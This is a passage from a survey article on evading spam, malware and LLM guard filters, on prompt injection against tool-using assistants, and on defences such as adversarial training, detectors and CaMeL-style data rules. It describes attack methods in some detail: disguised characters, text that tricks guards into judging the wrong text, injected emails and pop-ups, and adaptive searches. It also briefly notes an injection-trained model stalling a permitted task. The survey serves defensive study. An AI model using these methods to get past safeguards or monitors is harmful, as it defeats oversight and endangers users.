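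Without any access to the filters, the attacker has to guess which words are harmless. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers had already used this kind of padding and the filters had learned from it. Adding the most common English words helped, but the attacker needed roughly 850 or more. Words that were much more common in ordinary English than in spam worked far better, and an attacker can find them by comparing freely available samples of both.

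An attacker with an account behind the filter can send test messages and see which ones arrive. To find a message close to the threshold, Lowd and Meek changed a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time. When the filter's verdict changed, the last two versions lay on either side of the threshold. A word helps the attacker if adding it to the barely blocked version gets that message through. A longer procedure also identifies the most effective of these words.

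The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attacker's method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First helpful words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest helpful words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the target. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million messages past a filter, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

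The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary use, but it was easier to attack with test messages. It relied on a few very large weights. Its strongest harmless word covered 63% of the distance to the threshold for a typical spam message, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to attack than naive Bayes.

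These word counts are estimates from average weights. Lowd and Meek also added words to actual spam messages, stopping when a message got through or had 100 added words. With the strongest words, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. After retraining on 5,000 messages that included the padded spam, both filters recovered almost completely. But the attacker kept using the same word list, so the test doesn't show how the filters would do against someone who replaces the list after each retraining. Faster retraining also gives attackers more opportunities to poison the training data.

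### Malware that must still run

A spammer can add a word almost anywhere, but a small change to a program can break it. A malware detector usually turns a file into a list of features, such as its size, the operating-system functions it calls and the share of its bytes that look random. A researcher can run the evasion search on that list and find a slightly different list that the detector would accept. The attacker then needs a working program with exactly those features, and there may not be one.

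Some features are essential to the attack. Malware that encrypts a victim's documents has to open and overwrite files, so it can't drop the functions that do this. Other features change together. Suppose 90% of a 600-kilobyte file looks random. Adding 400 kilobytes of ordinary text reduces that share to 54%, but it also increases the size to 1,000 kilobytes and changes every other feature that depends on the file's contents. The detector might accept a 600-kilobyte file in which 54% looks random, but the attacker can't produce one by adding text.

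If $\phi$ turns a file $z$ into features, and $T$ is the set of changes that leave the program working, the attacker's real problem is

$$\min_{t \in T} f\big(\phi(t(z))\big)$$

An experiment that edits $\phi(z)$ directly leaves out $T$. Apruzzese's group raised this objection to applying image attacks to network traffic and program files. For the same reason, Severi's group had to write a program that could put their watermark into real Windows software. A success rate measured only on feature lists is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack works on real files.

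The restriction makes evasion harder but still possible. An attacker can change parts of a program file that never run or, with the source code, rebuild the program in many different forms. Checking the result is also easier than it is for spam, because the attacker can run each altered program on a test machine, while a spammer needs customers to show whether an altered advertisement still sells.

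### Guard models and disguised text

Guard models have a weakness that spam and malware detectors mostly lack, because a second model reads the text after the guard. An attacker can exploit this with a disguise that confuses the guard but not the second model. The disguise in Ball's theorem is a time-lock puzzle, but much simpler ones can be enough.

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested six detectors on 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. They altered the prompts with twelve methods that disguise characters, for example with lookalike letters or invisible symbols, and with eight existing programs that replace or misspell the words that most influence the detector's decision. Disguising characters requires no information about the detector, but the word changes work best with the detector's scores, which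 the researchers had for every detector except Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield.

The table shows the share of prompt injections that each detector missed, averaged over the methods in each class. The sixth detector, Nvidia's NeMo Guard, checks only for jailbreaks.

| Detector | Unchanged | Characters disguised | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield (Microsoft) | 41% | 72% | 63% |
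| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 0.2% | 70% | 3% |
| ProtectAI, first version | 62% | 77% | 95% |
| ProtectAI, second version | 16% | 20% | 68% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% | 88% | 15% |

The first column matters because a detector that misses 41% of unchanged attacks would miss many altered ones even if the alterations had no effect. The percentages for unchanged prompts appear to come from a larger set of 650, so the comparison is approximate. No detector did well against both classes. An attacker who chose the best method could do better than the averages, since one character disguise got past every detector every time.

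An attacker who gets only verdicts from one detector can use scores from another to guide changes to an input. Hackett and colleagues used the second version of ProtectAI's detector to decide which words to change, then sent the altered injections to Azure Prompt Shield. This raised the success rates of seven of the eight word-changing programs, with the best one rising from 65% to 73%. The gain was modest, but the only extra thing the attacker needed was a free model.

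The study's main weakness is that it counts a prompt as successful once the detector lets it through. Hackett and colleagues did some checks that the altered prompts still worked, but say more rigorous checks are needed. In one of their published examples, the program changed a request for "sensitive" information to one for "specific" information. The detector may have been right to rate the new request as less suspicious.

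### Retests of guard models in 2026

Later tests suggest that simple disguises have become less reliable against some detectors. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark of fixed attacks by Shire and Kim (2026), the second version of ProtectAI's detector caught 86% of ordinary injections and 91% of 405 disguised ones. The benchmark did not include the two disguises that had worked best on this detector in Hackett's study. Meta's newer Prompt Guard 2 caught only 37% of ordinary injections and 32% of disguised ones. The earlier Prompt Guard had caught nearly all of Hackett's unchanged injections, but the prompts were different, so the lower rate may not mean that the newer model is worse.

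The detectors that were good at catching attacks also flagged harmless prompts. ProtectAI's detector flagged 22% of a set of harmless prompts about security and related topics, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15%. Shire and Kim trained their own detectors, which scored very well on ordinary test data, but the best of these still blocked nearly a third of the harmless security-related prompts taken from public collections. These prompts were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms.

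Altering a harmful request can even make it easier to catch. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, a 2026 paper that presents a competing guard, compares existing guards. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B missed 8% of plain harmful requests and 15% of altered ones, but Llama-Guard-4-12B missed 38% of plain requests and only 16% of altered ones. Llama-Guard may treat unusual text itself as a sign of harm.

Fixed tests of this kind don't use what the attacker could learn from the guard. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 harmful prompts and full access to the guards. When an existing gradient method targeted only the chatbot, Prompt Guard 2 caught 61% of the prompts and Llama Guard 4 caught 92%. When the researchers also used the gradient to lower each guard's score, neither caught any. Full access is realistic here because anyone can download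 both models from Meta. The paper proposes a rival detector, which still caught 24 of the 50.

Attackers who know how a detector works don't always need gradients to evade it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, built a detector that compares each prompt with known attacks and uses a table of word similarities to recognise paraphrases. It caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, and none of 20 once the attacker knew the table. The table is closer to a written rule than to a trained classifier, so this weakness isn't limited to learned detectors.

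### Getting the guard to judge the wrong text

An attacker can also leave the harmful request undisguised and trick the guard into judging a different text. Many guards receive their instructions and the text to be judged in a single prompt. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, added material that imitated the layout of this prompt and contained a second, harmless text. The guard then tended to judge the harmless text, while the application passed on everything, including the harmful request.

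In the main test, a guard called Shieldstral flagged 75 harmful requests when they were presented alone, but passed all 75 when the extra text was added. Kanwat's explanation is that the guard was classifying the added text instead of the request, and a further experiment supports this. He used 40 added texts that ranged from harmless to harmful. Shieldstral passed 98% of the requests when it rated the added text harmless, and none when it rated the text clearly harmful. Results were mixed for texts in between, so the original request still had some influence.

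Kanwat then tried 52 variants of the attack on five guards. For each guard, the best variant got between 93% and 100% of the flagged requests through. Picking the best variant after testing overstates the attack's success, but one he had chosen before the final tests still succeeded 72% to 100% of the time. The attack worked even on gpt-oss-safeguard, which keeps its policy in a separate part of the prompt that outside text cannot enter. The explanation fits some guards better than others. On Llama Guard 3, harmless text added at the end got 41% of the flagged requests through without imitating any layout, and another guard was partly vulnerable to more general kinds of evasion.

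The percentages count only requests that the guard had flagged before the attack. They therefore leave out the 72% of harmful requests that ShieldGemma, another of the five guards, missed without any attack. Kanwat also measured only whether the attack got past the guard, but the harmful request stayed in the text unaltered, which makes it more likely to work on the model behind the guard than a heavily disguised one. Four of the guards were small, with at most 3 billion parameters. The fifth had 20 billion, and the best variant of the attack succeeded against it every time.

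Access to scores made a large difference here too. Kanwat trained a hardened version of Shieldstral that let through less than 2% of the attacks in a fixed test. A search guided by its scores then got past it on 47 of 50 requests. For 26 of those 47, the search also found ordinary harmless text that worked without imitating any layout, so the training had not removed a more general weakness.

### Indirect prompt injection

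When an assistant can use tools, an outsider with no access to it can still influence what it does. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to find an invoice and pay it. The assistant's software sends the model her request and a list of tools. The model outputs a call to search her inbox, and the software runs the search and adds the text of the emails to the model's prompt. An attacker needs only Alice's email address to send her an email containing an instruction to change the payee. If the search returns that email, the model may put the new payee in its next tool call, and the software then sends the money there.

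Greshake and others described this attack in 2023. AgentDojo, a benchmark Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, tests how well assistants resist it in a simulated environment. Munirathinam describes each test as pairing a user's ordinary task with an attacker's task planted in a tool's response.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) reports two measures besides the attack success rate, because an assistant could resist every attack by refusing to use its tools. Utility is the share of users' tasks that the assistant completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack is the same share when the tool responses contain injections. AgentDojo measures success by what has happened in the environment by the end of the run, such as whether a message was sent, so an assistant that repeats a malicious instruction without carrying it out does not count as compromised.

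Dhouib and colleagues tested Gemma, an open model from Google, on AgentDojo with no added defence. Attacks succeeded in 39.5% of runs, and Gemma completed 64.0% of users' tasks under attack. These figures add up to 103.5%, so in at least 3.5% of runs Gemma did what both the user and the attacker wanted. A user who checked only whether the task was finished would not have noticed the attack in those runs.

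The attack success rate fell to 1.0% after the model was trained against injections. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the result doesn't show how well the trained model would resist an attacker who could adjust them. The tests also always gave the assistant the tool the attacker wanted it to use. This is a sensible way to measure the model's own resistance, but it leaves out the protection a company gets by withholding that tool.

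### Web pages with harmless-looking instructions

Attackers can also inject instructions through what an assistant sees on a screen. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 test pages for *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. On each page, a pop-up asked the agent to do something ordinary, such as sign in again, but its button led to a page or file the attacker controlled. Another language model rewrote each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defended agent. The attackers knew how each defence worked but had no access to its parameters.

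On average, the attacks achieved their final goal 91.87% of the time across ten defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% of the time across eleven set-ups for agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and links. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded a file, granted a permission or typed into a fake sign-in page before any alarm. Any typed text counted, so the sign-in cases don't show that an agent would have given away a real password. The attacker must be able to display a pop-up on a page the agent visits, for example through an advertisement.

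More training would not fully solve this for a defence that receives only screenshots. A legitimate sign-in notice and a malicious one can look identical, because the button's destination appears only in the page's code. A detector given identical images must classify them the same way, so it either misses the attack or blocks the legitimate notice. A person who couldn't check the link would face the same difficulty. These attacks are more like ordinary phishing than like a hidden command that contradicts the user.

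### Language models that examine evidence

A company might also ask a language model to do some of a security analyst's work, such as deciding whether a reported email is phishing or whether a script is malicious. The evidence then comes from the person under suspicion. An attacker can write messages to the model in a script's comments, in text strings that a program never displays, or in email text that is the same colour as its background.

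The search is very loosely constrained here, because the attacker can rewrite a comment endlessly without changing what the script does. A signature matcher compares the comment's bytes with its patterns. An attacker can evade the matcher by changing the bytes it looks for, but can't give it instructions, because it doesn't follow any. An attacker also can't instruct a classifier that counts words or bytes. Added text can shift its score, but the meaning of the text has no effect.

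A guard model does a simple version of the analyst's job, since it answers a question about text that somebody else wrote, so Kanwat's experiments give some idea of which messages would work on the analyst. Telling Shieldstral to disregard the text above got none of the 75 requests through. Instructions alone succeeded at most 7% of the time on four of the five guards, and up to 20% on ShieldGemma. False records saying the text had already passed a safety check got between 6% and 19% of requests past Shieldstral. Imitating the layout of the prompt and supplying a second text to judge succeeded 96% of the time on the same requests.

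A company that tests its analyst model with obvious commands to report a file as safe could therefore get a reassuring result and still be vulnerable. It is unclear how far the figures apply to a larger model that writes a detailed report. Such a model might flag a strange second task in the evidence as a sign that the file is malicious, which a guard that only answers yes or no has little opportunity to do.

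The damage also depends on what the company does with the model's answer. If the company closes a case whenever the model labels a file clean, text hidden in the file can get it cleared despite every other sign that it is malicious. If the company investigates whenever either the model or a signature scanner raises an alarm, the hidden text cannot cancel a signature match, but it can still conceal new malware that only the model would have caught.

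## Experiments on defences against crafted inputs

Kanwat's hardened guard model resisted a fixed set of attacks but failed against a search with access to its scores. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of the twelve.

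### Four kinds of attacker

All of Nasr's attackers repeat the same cycle. They propose an input, score how close it came to the goal, keep the best attempts and use them to write the next ones. They differ mainly in how they come up with new inputs:

- A gradient method uses the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the attacks, and training rewards it for those that score well.
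- In the search, a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts and a second model grades the results from 1 to 10. The search may query the defended system up to 800 times per case.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the assistant's reasoning and tool calls before trying again.

Nasr and colleagues varied the attack methods by defence. They ran the search on eight defences for tool-using assistants in AgentDojo's simulated environment, and the competition covered several of the same eight. They attacked the other four defences with reinforcement learning, and one of those with the gradient method too. The results can't be used to rank the twelve defences because the benchmarks differ, but they show whether each one survives a serious effort to beat it.

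### Marking untrusted text

Two simple defences against prompt injection indicate which text the model should trust, without changing the model itself. Spotlighting adds special markers to the prompt so that the model can distinguish the user's request from untrusted text, such as the body of an email. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request comes last.

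Nasr and colleagues tested two defences, spotlighting and sandwiching. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but the researchers' own search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People in the competition found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

The 1% figure overstates how much the markers helped, because the model's developers had also trained it to resist injections, and the rate was only 5% without markers. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's 2025 model, markers reduced the success rate of fixed attacks only from 30% to 28%. Dhouib and colleagues later found that fixed attacks succeeded slightly more often on Gemma with markers (43.9%) than without them (39.5%), while sandwiching reduced the rate to 34.1%. The defences therefore did little on these two models even before an attacker adapted. Markers helped more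 on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, where they reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%.

One reason for the failures is that many successful injections present the attacker's action as a step needed to complete the user's request, such as a compulsory check before the assistant may open a list of participants. Repeating the request doesn't rule that step out. Sandwiching can also interfere with ordinary work. Without any attack, it cut Gemma's score on one tool-use benchmark from 57 to 33.

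RPO, another prompting defence, is meant to stop jailbreaks by searching for a defensive prompt that blocks a collection of known attacks. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time, and those using the gradient method succeeded 96% of the time.

### Training the model to resist

A developer can also change the model itself by training it on attacks. In adversarial training, the developer and an imagined attacker pull in opposite directions:

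$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{a \in A} L(\theta,\, x \oplus a,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input and $y$ for the correct response. The attacker inserts text $a$ from the set $A$ of possible attacks to produce $x \oplus a$, and $L$ measures how wrong the model's response is. The attacker chooses the text that makes $L$ largest for the current model, and the developer looks for parameters that keep this largest value small. The worst attack may change whenever the parameters do, so the developer has to search for it again during training.

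Many defences train on a list of attacks written in advance instead of searching for the strongest attacks during training. Training then covers only the listed attacks, and the model can do well by learning what they have in common. If they are all phrased as urgent orders, it may learn to ignore urgent orders but still follow a polite note about a new office procedure. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers met the same problem with image classifiers, where only training that optimised the attacks inside the training loop gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack it included.

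For language models, that inner search takes a lot of computation. Text can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, and Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable on it. Their search needed a median of 37 queries to find a successful attack on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections. At that rate, attacking 5,000 training examples once would take roughly 185,000 runs of the model, and the developer would have to repeat this as the model improved.

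Meta SecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but Nasr's search reached 96%. Meta SecAlign is a further-trained version of Llama-3.3 70B, so comparing the two models helps show the effect of that training. In Nasr's measurements, the training cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 35% to 5%, but the search's success rate fell only from 100% to 96%. The median number of queries rose from 14 to 37, so the training made attacks harder but rarely stopped them.

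Two other trained defences, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, failed in every case tested. StruQ trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, and it often failed because the injected text imitated the developer's own instructions. Circuit Breakers defends against jailbreaks and was tested on a standard set of harmful requests.

Training an assistant to resist injections can also make it worse at its job. Dhouib and colleagues describe a user who asks for a password change and tells the assistant to finish without further help. The website sends a verification code, which the assistant could look up with its tools. The original model looked up the code, but the model trained against injections stopped and asked the user for it. The trained model had apparently learned to distrust any guidance that arrived through a tool, even guidance it needed for the task.

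The effect shows up in their measurements of Gemma. SecAlign++, a newer version of Meta's method, reduced the success of fixed attacks on AgentDojo to 1.1%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 84.5% to 77.3%. On a benchmark in which outside text often contains legitimate instructions, the share fell from 61.7% to 45.6%. Dhouib's group avoided most of this loss by training a copy of the original model so that its next-word predictions on text with an injection matched the original's predictions on the same text without the injection. The copy completed 83.5% of the first set of tasks and 60.0% of the second. But the original model wrote the training injections in advance, so this method doesn't include the inner search either.

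### Guard models under adaptive attack

A detector can be added without retraining the assistant. Nasr and colleagues attacked four detectors, using a search that had access to each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. The table shows the results on AgentDojo when the defences protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last column shows GPT-5 Mini for comparison. MELON, in the last row, works differently from the four detectors above it.

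| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Search succeeds on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
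| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. A company that could tolerate so many failed tasks might do better to remove some of the assistant's tools. Dhouib's results with Prompt Guard 2 on Gemma show a similar trade-off. The detector reduced the success rate of fixed attacks by more than half, to 16.1%, but the share of users' tasks completed under attack fell from 64.0% to 42.9%.

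Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, such as a reminder that company policy requires an entry in a log. Real notes of this kind are common, and a detector that reads one out of context has little information to distinguish it from an injection. Nasr and colleagues conclude that flagging such notes would produce far more false alarms. They still consider detectors useful against careless attackers.

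MELON relies on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. It runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a dummy request to summarise the same text. If the assistant makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the text. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search beat this test 76% of the time without using any information about its design, because some injections took effect only in the first run. An attacker who knew the design succeeded 95% of the time by writing text with different instructions for different tasks.

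Detectors that read a model's internal activity have had similar problems. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker full access to one such detector, and its true-positive rate fell almost to zero. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) raised the attack success rate against another from a reported 0% to as much as 53%. Each group then proposed a replacement that did much better under the group's own adaptive attack. One caught 85% of jailbreaks, and the other held the attack success rate to 7%. Only their designers have tested these replacements, and most of the twelve defences in Nasr's study also looked good at that stage. These two groups did at least attack their own work with full knowledge of it.

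### How much the attackers' advantages mattered

The attackers in Nasr's experiments had advantages that most criminals would lack. The search could make 800 attempts and see scores, and the participants could see the assistant's reasoning. Someone who attacks a company by email usually gets no feedback, and repeated failures may attract attention.

The search seldom needed 800 tries. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. In Zhang and colleagues' pop-up experiments on web agents, ten rounds were enough, and the successful pop-ups also worked unchanged on other agents. An attacker can therefore often develop an attack on a similar assistant and send the victim only the finished version.

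The competition results are more encouraging for defenders when attackers can't practise. At most 1.4% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded in any challenge for which Nasr and colleagues list its results. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% succeeded in one of those challenges, even with spotlighting. The choice of model made far more difference here than spotlighting did. On four of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with spotlighting than without it. This doesn't show that spotlighting did harm, because different people took part and they learned as they went.

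Nasr's group also compared people with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one participant succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each combination independently while the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A company that tests its defences with an automated search alone will probably still miss some attacks that people would find.

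### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence in favour of learned filters comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that targets universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work for many harmful questions. The developers write a "constitution" that describes harmful content, such as questions about chemical weapons, and permissible content, such as ordinary chemistry questions. Language models use it to generate large numbers of training examples for two classifiers. One reads what the user sends, and the other reads the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. When a new kind of attack appears, the developers can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

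Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system. The prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. An updated version did about as well on artificial tests, with only 0.38% more refusals, but the red-teaming result applies to the prototype. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first generation increased computing costs by 23.7%, and that someone found one universal jailbreak when the company offered rewards for breaking it.

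The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The first version examined answers in isolation, so an attacker could get the model to disguise harmful content in a form that looked harmless without the question. To save money, the new version first checks all traffic with a probe, which uses internal activity the model has already computed, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* reports that the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges. The final decision gives the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%.

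*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, down from an earlier 0.38%. It also reports a 40-fold reduction in computation, but the baseline is a single large classifier that reads every exchange, so the reduction doesn't apply to the original system's 23.7% overhead. Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the new system and made about 198,000 attempts, and its developers concluded that it gives robust protection against universal jailbreaks.

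This is much stronger evidence than a low score on a fixed list of attacks, because people were trying to beat the system. But it comes from the company that built the system. The system was also not among the twelve defences in Nasr's study, so how it would do against that study's attack search is unknown.

Detecting jailbreaks may also suit a learned filter unusually well. A jailbreak meant to obtain instructions for a weapon succeeds only if the model produces them, and a classifier that reads the whole exchange has a good chance of recognising them. A successful prompt injection may produce only an ordinary email to the wrong person, with nothing in its wording for a classifier to recognise. Good results against jailbreaks therefore don't necessarily carry over to prompt injection.

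### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Structural rules limit what an injection can do without having to recognise it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an assistant so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. Each design gives up some flexibility.

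| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A malicious user can pick any action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Get one document wrongly accepted or rejected |
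| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads it but has no tools | Corrupt the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any untrusted text arrives, and ordinary software runs it | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Plant instructions in text that remains |

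CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, follows the fifth pattern but also records where every value came from and checks this before each action. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the checks as short Python functions that inspect a tool call and its arguments and allow or refuse the call.

Take Alice's invoice again. She asks her assistant to pay the supplier, Birchwood, and an attacker's email says that Birchwood has changed banks. A system like CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

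1. A privileged model sees Alice's request and the list of tools, but no emails. It writes a program that finds the invoice, extracts the account number and the amount, and makes the payment.
2. The program finds the attacker's email and gives it to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The email fools this model, and it returns the attacker's account number.
3. The software that runs the program labels the number as coming from an outside email.
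4. The rule for payments accepts an account number only from Alice herself or from the company's list of suppliers. The label shows that this one came from neither, so the software refuses the transfer.

The attack fooled the model completely, but the rule blocked the payment without any part of the system having to recognise that the email was malicious. If Birchwood really had changed banks, the rule would have blocked that payment too, until somebody updated the supplier list.

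Fixing the plan in advance would not have been enough here, because the plan already included a payment and the attacker only had to change where the money went. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL with and without its rules about data. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded on one model. With them, every attack failed, but the assistant also completed far fewer tasks.

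Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar defences out of their search. With these defences, the assistant makes its plan before it reads the injected text, so the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such defences suit only a limited range of tasks. Their study therefore doesn't compare structural rules with learned defences on equal terms.

### Passing on numbers instead of text

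Some tasks require the planning model to learn something about what the untrusted text contains. An assistant that fixes software bugs, for example, needs information from bug reports, which anyone can write. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the quarantined model reads the report and may pass on only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer has approved. For a bug report, these could be the type of bug and the line where it occurs.

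Jacob and colleagues' shopping assistant uses the same idea for product reviews. The quarantined model turns each review into two numbers: how strongly it supports the product, from 0 to 10, and how relevant it is. A hostile review may contain any instruction, but the planning model receives only the two numbers. Jacob and colleagues also limit how many values can pass at once, since a long enough list of numbers could encode a message. The attack success rate fell to zero in all three of their test cases, including an assistant that schedules meetings.

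A review that falsely praises a bad product still gets a 10, and the assistant may buy the product. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading content from the attacks they try to stop because it doesn't change the assistant's task. This is a reasonable definition of prompt injection, but the user may still end up with the bad product.

### What the rules cost

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, compared five structural defences on 15 open models, most of them small enough to run on a user's own machine. In four of the defences, the assistant's own model writes part of the rules: a list of permissions in Progent, a plan of tool calls in IPIGuard, a planned sequence with a checklist in DRIFT, and a program in CaMeL. The fifth, their own CapLite, derives its rules from the tool descriptions by a fixed procedure. The figures are averages over the 15 models under one of AgentDojo's fixed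 attacks.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 3.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.5% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.1% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 17,100 |

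The two safest defences cut the number of ordinary tasks completed by more than half. They are safe partly because they do less, since an assistant that rarely sends messages or makes payments will rarely do so for an attacker. CapLite took an action that changed something, such as sending a message, in only about a quarter of the runs under attack.

The results also depend on who writes the rules. In Progent, the model writes the permissions, which makes Progent partly a learned control. A mistake by the model can let an attack through, and 676 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. In two families of models, attacks on Progent succeeded more often as the models got larger, probably because larger models followed injected instructions more readily. CaMeL's designers wrote its rules about data, and the model writes only the program. Mistakes in the program mostly stopped it from running, which happened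 68% of the time with the worst model.

CaMeL is at a disadvantage on small models, since its designers tested it mainly on large ones. In Xu's test, two of the larger Gemma models wrote CaMeL's programs reliably, and on those models CaMeL completed 12 to 14 percentage points more tasks under attack than CapLite did.

CapLite's rule is stricter than the one in Alice's example. Before the assistant reads anything, it must commit to every action that changes something, and Alice's request must contain each recipient, amount and destination. "Pay Birchwood's invoice" would not meet this rule because the amount appears only in the invoice, so the assistant would have to ask her. Xu and colleagues counted every such question as a failed task, and these questions accounted for 8% to 12% of the failures. The assistant would be somewhat more useful if a person were there to answer them.

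Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that users asked to confirm actions may approve unsafe ones when they are tired or overloaded. If Alice confirms thirty genuine payments a day, she may not look closely at the thirty-first. A rule that requires confirmation only when an account number is new would interrupt her less often and give her a better reason to check.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before it sees any results, so developers must document in advance what every tool returns. They need to do this only once for each set of tools, but running costs are harder to avoid. On 17 computer-use tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that models wrote about 456,000 tokens with CaMeL and 13,000 without it. The assistant had up to five attempts at each task when a defence was on, which may explain part of the increase. CaMeL cost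 $5.40 in total, compared with $76.07 for Fides, another defence that tracks where data came from.

### Harm through permitted actions

Even a rule that works perfectly doesn't stop attacks that use only what it permits. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a second email, but it can change what the boss reads. CapLite has the same gap because it doesn't restrict the text of messages. Xu and colleagues excluded 20 of the 949 test cases from their attack success rate because the attacker in those cases only wanted a particular sentence in the assistant's answer, which CapLite doesn't prevent.

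Sometimes a user's own request lets an attacker control what the assistant does. One AgentDojo task tells the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. If an attacker wrote the file, the assistant obeys the attacker by obeying the user. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four separately designed systems failed on much the same few cases, and treats these failures as a limit of any defence that works by tracking data. Such a defence can label the data, but the software can't determine from a label whether the user should have trusted the file.

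Actions that are each permitted can also be harmful in combination. Wang and colleagues list this among CaMeL's gaps, along with its assumptions that the user's request is honest and the rules are correct. For example, a company might let its assistant copy customer names into a shared calendar and let a booking service read that calendar. Each permission may be sensible on its own, but together they give the booking service the customers' names.

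## Rules under attack, and rules and learned detectors tested on the same inputs

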